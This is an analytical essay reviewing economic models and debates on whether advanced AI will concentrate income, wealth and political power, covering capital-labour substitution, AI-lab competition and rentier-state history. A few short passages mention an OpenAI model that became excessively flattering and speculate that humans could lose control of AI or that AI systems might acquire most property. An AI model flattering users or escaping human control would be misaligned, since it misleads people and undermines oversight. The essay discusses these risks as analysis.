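Productivity has not risen as sharply as it should have if AI were already doing a great deal of people's work. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. Furman calls the signs of AI in the productivity data "debatable and not large". In July, according to 冯, he put AI's total contribution since 2019 at about half a percentage point, or roughly a thirtieth of all productivity growth in that time. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In a survey reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives at firms that do use it said it had helped them more with innovation and sales than with cutting costs.

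The Express Tribune's *AI and widening wealth gap* (2026) quotes Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, calling AI "a source of divergence within countries and across countries". She was referring to the gap between the best adopters and the laggards, which may lead to a gap in incomes but isn't one yet. The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026) goes further and reports mounting evidence that AI is helping the richest people and cities pull ahead. That claim fits the data on share prices better than the data on jobs.

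ITIF's *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* argues that automating well-paid work such as law and consulting would reduce inequality in pay by leaving fewer high earners and making their services cheaper for everyone else. This is plausible given who uses AI now. Barr cites a survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less. The less educated will fall behind if AI mainly helps the people who use it, but they may be safer if it mainly replaces those users.

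Leigh expects AI to bring workers' wages closer together but still make society more unequal, because automation raises the return to wealth and a few companies could charge the whole economy for access to their models. If a law firm replaced half its lawyers with software, inequality among its employees would fall, but the firm's partners and the software's owners would share the savings.

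## Economic models of who earns when machines can replace labour

Statistics on pay and profits come from an economy that still needs most of its workers, so economists use models to work out what might happen if it stopped needing them. In many of these models, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ (sigma). As machines accumulate, workers' share of income rises if σ is below 1, and the owners' share rises if σ is above 1. With σ above 1 and enough machines, the owners' share can get close to 100%.

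### How σ divides income

σ measures how strongly firms respond to relative costs. Suppose wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5. A common formula for an economy with a constant σ is

$$Y = A\left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

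where $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour, $A$ general productivity and $\alpha$ the weight of capital in production. If competition makes firms pay for each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output, then

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

When owners add machines, they have more to rent out, but each machine earns less because machines are less scarce. The drop in earnings per machine outweighs the increase in machines when σ is below 1, which makes the exponent negative, but not when σ is above 1.

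Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labour with 60%, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.67. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so doubling capital per worker halves the ratio to 0.33 and capital's share falls to 25%. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so doubling capital per worker multiplies the ratio by about 1.41 and capital's share rises to about 48%. The table adds a hundredfold increase in capital per worker and compares output and wages per worker with their starting levels.

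| Capital per worker | σ | Capital share | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.5 | 25% | × 1.25 | × 1.56 |
| Doubles | 1 | 40% | × 1.32 | × 1.32 |
| Doubles | 2 | 48% | × 1.36 | × 1.17 |
| Rises a hundredfold | 0.5 | 0.7% | × 1.7 | × 2.7 |
| Rises a hundredfold | 1 | 40% | × 6.3 | × 6.3 |
| Rises a hundredfold | 2 | 87% | × 21 | × 4.6 |

If the number of machines grows a hundredfold, their owners' total income falls by 97% when σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, is 0.5, and rises to 46 times its earlier level when σ is 2.

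Wages rise in every row because the table only adds more machines of a kind that already exists. A new technology that takes over workers' tasks changes the formula, and wages can then fall. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recounts that the economist David Ricardo dismissed this possibility before Parliament in 1819, but by 1821 had concluded that machinery was "often very injurious" to workers. By June 2026, Krugman himself was more sceptical of the extreme scenarios than he had been a few months earlier, though more worried about what AI will do to the value of traditional skills.

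Most estimates so far put σ below 1. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate it at 0.92 for the United States between 1954 and 2019 and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries, though the second estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be above 1. At 0.92, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker would lower capital's share of income from 40% to about 31%. The debate about AI is therefore mostly over whether it will push σ above 1, and how far.

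### Why AI might make Piketty right

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. He thought only strong redistribution or a shock such as a major war would interrupt this. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but would probably be right about a world with advanced AI.

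Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* begins with a condition that Piketty's argument depends on: concentrated ownership of something makes incomes very unequal only if that thing earns a large part of national income. Two firms grow most of America's carrots, for example, but this has little effect on inequality because carrots earn so little of national income. For inequality to keep rising, capital's share of income therefore has to stay high or rise as the rich accumulate more capital. This requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to be above 1.

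Several findings suggest that capital has not easily replaced labour so far. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, although the amount of capital has grown enormously. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies also found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

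Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which also suggests that labour is what runs short. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, a 1% improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in the workers, so inventors would try to get more out of each machine. And if capital could already multiply without more workers, each technical advance should have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady.

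Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when capital was scarcer than before or since and its share of income dipped. If σ were below 1, this scarcity should have raised the share. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite work by Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share moved in opposite directions. Their reply seems reasonable, although the recent rise in the American capital share is hard to explain on their account. Economists have other explanations for that rise, including globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms.

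The answer would change under full automation, which Trammell and Patel define as a state in which every product has a machine-made version or close substitute and machines are abundant. They compare owners of capital to people who own the oases in a desert. Each owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes almost worthless and everyone else benefits. Hammers have followed this pattern, because a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, but a robot that needs nobody to hold it could stay useful however many others there were.

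If all income went to capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth is now. The American Gini coefficient for income before redistribution would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. It would probably rise further, because poorer people hold less of their wealth in assets used to build or run robots. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes.

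Company shares should do better, and far fewer people own them. In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans held 54% of the publicly traded shares that households owned, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorer half held 1%. These figures imply a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for share ownership, since holdings also vary within each group. By comparison, the highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

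### How fortunes pull apart

Inequality would at least stop growing at that point if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. But small differences in either compound. If a family starts with wealth $W_0$, earns a yearly return $r$ and reinvests a fraction $s$ of it, then after $t$ years it has

$$W_t = W_0(1 + sr)^t$$

Suppose one family has $1 million and earns 7% a year, another has $100,000 and earns 5%, and both reinvest everything. After 30 years they have $7.6 million and $432,000, so the richer family has gone from 10 times as much wealth as the other to almost 18 times. After a century they have $868 million and $13 million, a ratio of 66. The gap of two percentage points is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much returns would differ.

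Saving habits matter more when returns are high. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn equal returns, but one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 60%. At a return of 5%, the first is about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 30 years. At 30%, which is conceivable if robots can build robots, it is nine times as rich.

Wealth has been unequal for centuries without a few families ending up with everything, partly because people could overtake the heirs of older fortunes by saving wages or starting companies, and partly because heirs spent a lot. Trammell and Patel think full automation would weaken both checks. Nobody could build a fortune from wages, and the entrepreneurs would be machines owned by investors. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back, so the rich would have more reason to put their wealth in trusts that prevent heirs from spending it.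 Skill at investing would matter little once AI did the investing, but a larger fortune could buy more AI advice.

The rich would also be able to make investments that others can't. Private companies, whose shares are not on the stock market, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. This share has grown partly because more of a company's value now lies in its technology, which small investors find hard to judge and companies would rather not explain in public. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have even less reason to go public, because it would only give them access to the little money that everyone else had.

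This last part of the argument is the least certain. The essay's example of a company closed to ordinary savers was xAI. Its parent, SpaceX, has since gone public, although ordinary savers missed the growth before that. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could make companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool. But these changes would have to eliminate the gap in returns entirely to stop fortunes from diverging, and differences in saving would remain.

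### The end of catch-up growth?

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many people whose work produced little, and they could make that work more valuable by importing equipment and methods. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how labour-saving technology could stop poorer countries from catching up, or even make them fall further behind.

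In one model, a poor country has labour but no capital. It exports simple goods such as textiles and uses the money to buy food, while richer countries combine its goods with their capital. Then a new technology allows producers to rely more on capital. World output rises, which increases the demand for labour, but labour gets a smaller share of that output. Whether the poor country gains or loses depends on which effect is larger.

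Suppose capital's share of world income rises from 40% to 50%. If the world has three times the capital per worker needed to make the new technology worth using, output rises by 12% but the poor country's income falls by 7%. If it has ten times the capital needed, output rises by 26% and the poor country's income rises by 5%. A technology only slightly better than the workers it replaces can therefore harm them more than a much better one.

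These are short-run effects. In the long run, higher returns lead investors to build more capital, and in a model with only capital and labour, the added capital usually makes workers better off than before. But production also needs land, energy and minerals, and if these are scarce, their owners may take the gains while workers lose. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if machines could replace workers perfectly, all the long-run gains would go to the owners of natural resources.

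Trammell and Patel expect capital to keep most of the gains for a long time, because natural resources currently earn only about 5% of world income. They also note that foreigners own much of the wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's natural resources. A few resource-rich places could still catch up. American companies are already building data centres in the oil-rich Gulf states.

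Within one country, a government can tax the winners from a new technology to compensate the losers, but there is no world government to do this across borders. Having robots also isn't enough for a poor country if foreigners own them. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the rent on foreign-owned machines leaves the country.

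Catch-up has not necessarily ended, because the prediction concerns technology that saves a great deal of labour. AI may instead make people's work more valuable, as the microscope did. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider this possible, and think that countries such as China, which no longer depend on cheap labour, may be among the winners.

### Would people still have something to sell?

One objection is that people will still want things from other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) predicts that human art, companionship and courtship will keep their value because they are human. He adds that new work has always appeared in the past. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and about 1% do now, but their descendants found other jobs, including new ones such as podcasting.

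A modest preference for work done by people might be enough to keep wages rising. If output grew tenfold and people spent 10% of it on each other's work, the labour share would fall from 60% to 10%, but total pay would rise by two-thirds. But the owners of capital would do most of the buying, and they might spend their money on a small number of famous musicians rather than on millions of waiters.

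Trammell and Patel reply that their argument holds even if human jobs remain, as long as buyers treat the machine-made version as a fairly good substitute and so don't spend ever more on the human one as machines become cheaper. The farming example doesn't settle this, because farm workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Thompson notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made videos, had fallen to 59th place in the App Store by January 2026, well below many apps for human-made posts. But even if people care whether a human made a video, they may not care whether a human drove a lorry.

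Workers could do even better if machines remained unable to do a few essential things. Everything else would become cheap, and people would spend more of their income on whatever still required a human. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, if AI remains a tool that people have to operate, the share of income going to AI shrinks towards zero as AI becomes abundant, while the people who operate it are well paid because they are scarce. Trammell and Patel accept this but doubt that it would last, because higher wages make it more profitable to automate the remaining tasks.

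In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that σ will rise above 1 and that capital's share will grow, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but he doubts that it would reach 100%. For the share to approach 100%, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people at every task or capital must accumulate forever. Investors keep adding machines only if each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a machine has to earn 33% a year, no matter how many others there are.

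That is a high hurdle, although a robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year would clear it. Hardware loses value so fast because newer hardware does more for the same money, which benefits anyone buying the next machine. Inequality can also be high before capital's share reaches 100%. In the ten-person economy with one owner, the Gini coefficient is 0.7 when capital's share is 80%, and 0.9 when it is 100%. Albrecht is right that the endpoint requires extreme assumptions, but his intermediate case would still be far more unequal than today.

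### Can wages rise while the labour share falls?

Wages can rise while the labour share falls, as the ten-person economy and the rows with σ above 1 show. Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labour share usually raises wages. The average hourly wage is the labour share times output per hour, and automation lowers the share but raises output per hour. When the labour share is high, the gain in output can outweigh the fall in the share. The wage peaks at some intermediate share and approaches zero as the share does. They estimate that all twelve rich countries have a labour share above that peak. In the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise average wages by 2.4%, and that the fall in the share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

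The size and even the direction of this estimate depend on the unit used to measure capital, because the formula behind it contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work. For the same σ, when the labour share falls, the average wage rises if capital is measured in dollars but falls if it is measured in thousands of dollars.

The general point still holds because it doesn't depend on the estimate. But averages don't show what happens to workers who lose their jobs, and labour's share can also fall for reasons that don't raise output. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall if firms gain their larger share through market power. They also warn that if workers own little capital, the concentration of income may threaten democracy even while pay rises.

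### Would property rights survive?

The argument that the heirs of today's rich will own almost everything assumes that somebody will still enforce their claims. Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AI could do everything humans do but remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks humans would more likely lose control of it. If they didn't, he expects that ideas about property would change a great deal as abundance spread.

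In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion follows easily from the premises but finds several of the premises implausible. Humans would have to survive, remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions among minds more capable than theirs. Governments would have to honour property claims of any size. If the law let AI systems own property, they might invest better than people and end up with most of it. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

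Property rights might weaken, which is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts about who will inherit what. Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows if capital drives growth, and they leave aside many other consequences of AI. Weaker property rights wouldn't necessarily lead to equality. Voters might decide to share out the machines, but whoever controls the machines might instead seize everything else.

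Thompson also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted. Mowshowitz partly agrees, and would happily live in comfort while someone else owned a galaxy. But people with neither wages nor capital can't buy anything, however low prices fall, so somebody would have to give them an income. He thinks this would cost very little compared with the total wealth of such a world, but whether the people who controlled that wealth would choose to pay is a political question.

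### One laboratory or many?

All of these models can apply to an economy with thousands of competing firms. A separate worry is that a few AI companies will dominate their market and charge everyone else high prices.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. With $C$ for cost and $Q$ for quantity, this means

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

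AI has some of the features that lead a few companies to dominate a market. Training a model costs far more than running it, and a company with more customers gets more data for improving its models, as Sharp and colleagues point out. A company can also sell the same model for uses as different as planning holidays and finding errors in software.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that such spending had been roughly tripling every year. At that rate, it would reach about $350 billion in 2030, which very few organisations could afford. Good researchers also prefer to work where they have the most computing power. One 2024 estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to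 Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree, at least about the models themselves. They argue that training is expensive only for a company that wants the best model. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, though this excludes the research that made it possible. The cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. A company can therefore charge high prices only for what its newest model can do that cheaper models can't.

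Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will give the leaders a lasting advantage. Recent progress has come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires good problems and good simulated environments, which engineers can build without a billion users. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could become important again if models have to learn jobs in the physical world.

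They argue that fixed costs matter only in comparison with the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion a year to run it and $13 billion in revenue. If two firms each trained their own model and divided the customers, the total cost would be $7 billion instead of $6 billion. With five firms, the total would be $10 billion, which is still less than the revenue, although competition would also reduce revenue.

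By these numbers, the industry is strictly a natural monopoly, since one firm is cheaper than two, but the waste from having several firms could be small enough for all of them to survive. However, the numbers may understate the cost of staying competitive. The leading laboratories lose a lot of money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. If a company has to keep spending on research to remain competitive, that spending is also a fixed cost, and a far larger one than a single training run.

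So far the market for AI models has looked competitive. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of other models. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running them. Users who compared answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which shows that newcomers can enter, at least with backing from someone as rich as Elon Musk. Barnett (2026), writing about antitrust law, sees little reason for governments to intervene yet, because the large platforms compete with each other and with specialised developers.

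A few large firms that overtake each other therefore seem more likely than a permanent monopoly, though this could change if having the best model helped a company build the next one much faster. Goldstein and Salib think some temporary market power is useful, because companies need the prospect of profit to invest in better models. They leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, and agree that those markets are more concentrated.

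### Why competition between laboratories may not help workers

If AI companies compete hard, their customers gain. Goldstein and Salib imagine that by 2045 four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has annual revenue of $10 trillion. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1%, similar to those of American grocery shops, so each makes $100 billion in profit in a world economy of $672 trillion. Society has done very well even though AI investors have done badly, and wealth may be more equally distributed than it is today. But they add that this wouldn't guarantee that ordinary people received the gains.

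Competition among AI laboratories can transfer their profit to clients and leave workers worse off. If a translator earns $40 for a job that an AI can do with $2 of computing, a laboratory with a monopoly might charge $30. The client would save $10 and the laboratory would make $28, unless the translator kept the job by accepting a little less than $30. If competition pushed the price down to $2, the client would save $38, but the translator would have to work for less than $2 to keep the job.

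A translator who loses work to AI still gains if AI makes the things they buy cheaper. Those lower prices may be worth more than the lost work to a translator with other income, but very little to one whose only income came from translating.

Competition doesn't restore labour's share in the economy as a whole either. The formula that gave capital 87% of income when σ was 2 assumed perfect competition. Owners got most of the income because they had so many machines and the machines could do so much of the work.

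In a model by Growiec and colleagues, income can become concentrated even if AI laboratories make little profit. Production in the model needs both thinking and physical equipment. Once AI can do all the thinking and software is abundant, the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce input. The share of income going to their owners then rises towards 100%, while the companies that write the software could earn almost nothing. Competition among hardware makers would lower the price of each machine, but whoever bought the machines would still receive the income from them.

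Railways are a more hopeful precedent. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth railways brought went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to move, rather than to railway owners. A farmer with wheat to sell could profit from a cheap railway without owning any of it. Workers could profit from cheap AI in the same way if it raised the value of something they own or something only they can do.

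## Why citizens might lose political leverage, and what history shows

A falling labour share doesn't by itself take away people's political power, because those who own and earn little can still vote. But governments may listen to people mainly because rulers need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and people can refuse. If machines did the work and the fighting, and a few AI companies paid most of the tax, refusing would no longer hurt anyone powerful. Harari made this argument without spelling out the steps, which other writers have filled in.

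Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish explicit influence on a government, such as elections, from the implicit influence people have because the government needs their cooperation. Even dictators need it, and their police may refuse to shoot at a crowd, particularly if they have relatives in it. A government that wants skilled workers also has to educate them, and educated people tend to ask more of their government. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in schooling, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about employers. Silicon Valley companies did their engineers' laundry because the engineers could have left for a rival.

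### Why would an elite share power?

The best-known formal version of this argument is *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why a rich elite would let poor people vote when poor voters would probably tax the rich. They answer that the elite feared a revolution, and that a promise of money wouldn't have prevented one.

Suppose a country has 90 workers and 10 owners, and a total income of 1,000 a year. Each worker earns 5, and the owners share the other 550. In the model, a revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. If $Y$ is total income, $\mu$ the fraction that survives and $n$ the number of workers, each worker then gets

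$$\frac{\mu Y}{n}$$

If the revolution destroys 40% of the economy, each worker gets about 6.7, which is more than 5. If it destroys 60%, each worker gets 4.4 and has no reason to revolt.

Workers can't organise a revolution every year. The owners could pay each of them an extra 2 in the years when a revolution is possible, but would stop once the danger had passed. If a revolution is possible in one year out of ten, the extra 2 averages only 0.2 a year, and the workers would do better to revolt while they can. The vote solves this problem because the workers are a majority and can tax the owners every year. This gives each worker an income of 7 a year, more than the 6.7 they would get from a revolution.

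Oddly, this means that better-organised workers may be less likely to get the vote. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, the payments would average 1.8 a year and they might settle for that. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state in the 19th century. (German men could already vote for the national parliament, but it had little control over the government. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also posted a correction to the paper, though the arithmetic here doesn't depend on the original's exact conditions.)

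British history fits the model reasonably well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Other possible explanations are that the elite's values changed, that rival politicians wanted new supporters, or that the middle class forced the change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they think fear of revolution was the main reason poorer people won the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

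von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arise, doubts this. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. This seems like weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because a general strike or a mutiny can threaten a government without any private guns. But Grey's remark is weak evidence for them too, since a politician who wants to pass a reform has good reason to exaggerate the danger of refusing it.

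### A ruler's calculation before and after automation

An elite can also use force. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *Democratization or Repression?*, argue that small concessions may look like weakness and encourage further demands, so the elite may have to choose between repression and full democracy. The table compares these two options for the owners in the example above, using invented numbers.

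Suppose automation doubles the country's income to 2,000 and machines now do most of the policing. The owners get 1,900 of that income, so each worker's income falls from 5 to about 1.1. If workers had the vote, they would again raise their incomes to 7 each.

| Yearly cost to the owners | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Police and soldiers | 80 | 20 |
| Profits lost to strikes | 70 | 0 |
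| Risk of losing everything | 10% of 550 = 55 | 1% of 1,900 = 19 |
| **Repression, total** | **205** | **39** |
| **Giving workers the vote** | **180** | **530** |

Before automation, the owners save money by giving workers the vote. Afterwards, repression costs them less than a tenth as much as democracy. The workers would gain far more from a revolution (13.3 each instead of 1.1, if it again destroys 40% of the economy), but they are much less likely to win one.

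Repression would be cheaper than democracy even without machine police. With human police at the old cost of 80 and the old 10% risk, it would cost 270, about half as much as democracy, because strikes no longer matter and the workers need so much more. With machine police, democracy is cheaper only if a revolt has more than about a 27% chance of succeeding, up from 6% before automation.

However, the owners could easily afford to be generous. If they paid the 530, they would keep 1,370, about two and a half times what they had before automation. They would also give up a smaller share of their income than in the first column (28% instead of 33%). The example treats the owners as a single person who cares only about money, but real elites disagree with each other, and many rich people would pay a good deal to avoid living in a police state.

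### Does anyone have to intend it?

The owners in this example choose repression deliberately. Other versions of the argument require less and less intent.

Drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson, *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues that industrialization gave elites less reason to resist democracy. Factory owners had less to fear from it than landlords did, because a factory is harder to divide among voters than an estate, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as schools. Resisting democracy also became riskier, because industrial cities made it easier for crowds to gather, and mass armies gave ordinary men weapons and training. Automation would reverse most of this. Elites would gain nothing from schools and have little to fear from crowds. They would also face more radical demands, because most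 people would depend on welfare payments and nobody could claim to have earned a fortune by working.

Democracy could decline without anyone plotting against it if elites simply became less willing to make concessions, perhaps over centuries. Garfinkel considers a major decline more likely than not, partly because dictatorship has been the normal form of government for most of the past 5,000 years. Europe's witch hunts show that a trend can last a couple of centuries and then reverse. But Christianity and Islam have kept their gains for much longer, and without a count of how often such trends reverse, we can't infer much from these examples about the odds of a democratic decline.

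Drago and Laine think governments and companies invest in people because it pays, and expect them to neglect people and put the money into AI once it doesn't. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but the government would have no economic reason to fund the school. Drago and Laine also think a country that kept investing in its people out of kindness would be at a disadvantage, since its rivals could spend the same money on better AI.

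Kulveit and colleagues go furthest, arguing that nobody has to want the outcome or even benefit from it. A minister lets an AI draft a bill because it is faster, a court uses one to clear its backlog, and a tax office uses one to catch fraud. Each decision is sensible, and each AI may do exactly what its users ask. The country still holds elections, but eventually politicians rely on AI to tell them what the law is, and officials can't explain or change much of what the government does. This could leave even the rich with little control, whereas the other versions of the argument mostly describe power moving from many people to a few.

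The difference matters for prevention. Laws against coups and corruption may stop an ambitious group, but they don't help if there is no group. But for citizens to lose leverage without anyone intending it, a great many people would have to miss the problem or fail to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which then makes it easier to replace more people. That could happen, as it did with tobacco companies for decades, though governments eventually restricted tobacco despite the companies' influence.

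### Oil and democracy

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil, and little from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine think AI could make governments more like this. In 2022, taxes on companies provided only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

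In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after adjusting for income and other differences. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pay for more police and soldiers, and get rich without the kind of economic development that moves people into skilled jobs.

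Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries with one another can mislead. The Gulf monarchies were not democracies before they found oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it can't build other industries. So they compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found that, on average, countries didn't become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

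Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, offered a way to reconcile the two findings. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments took over the industry. Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies only after that change. If they are right, whether a country's rulers get the oil money matters more than whether the country has oil.

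Rulers who do get the money can still spend it very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. (Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper about taxing AI, say that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with these figures.)

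Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a long rebellion in the south. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that a credible threat wins concessions, though the sultan conceded hospitals and schools rather than the vote. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a government with AI might detect and stop a revolt early, and could then withdraw these services.

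Oil wealth is a decent analogy for AI wealth in a dictatorship that owns its country's AI industry. It is a much worse one for the United States, where private companies own the models and the government gets most of its revenue by taxing people's incomes. The companies would collect the rent first, and the government would have to tax them to get any of it. Oil also runs out and its price fluctuates, which gives a sensible ruler some reason to develop other industries. And an oil state still needs human soldiers and police. If AI replaced them too, citizens could have less leverage than they have in any oil state today.

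### Norway

Norway is the obvious counterexample. It found a lot of oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. By 2025 it had saved about $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or just over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic stayed that way.

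This is encouraging for today's democracies. It suggests that the order of events matters a lot, and that voters who already control a government when the money arrives can keep control of it.

But Norway has never tested what happens when a government stops needing its people. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegians have jobs. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, which comes to

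$$\$300{,}000 \times 0.03 = \$9{,}000$$

per person. That is a useful sum, but nobody in Norway could live comfortably on it. Norwegians who disliked how their government used the oil money could still strike or vote it out. In a fully automated economy they would have only the vote.

### Soldiers and voters

It is hard to pay people enough to risk their lives in war, and a ruler can easily break a promise to pay them afterward. The vote is a more credible reward, according to an argument that von Knebel attributes to Ticchi and Vindigni. Von Knebel also notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women over 30, in 1918.

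The timing is suggestive, but wars also bring down governments and discredit the people who started them. There are also many exceptions. Prussia conscripted men throughout the 19th century, but from 1849 it gave much more weight to the votes of those who paid more tax. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand's women got the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without having to fight in a war.

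Drago and Laine trace the link to the Bronze Age. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite with chariots had the best weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. This may have been true in some places, but the kings of Assyria and Persia also had large armies with iron weapons and shared little power with their soldiers.

A better test for AI is what happened when governments stopped needing mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) argues that railways made such armies possible and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late 20th century. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most of western Europe followed over the next few decades. None of these countries took the vote away from the men they no longer needed to conscript.

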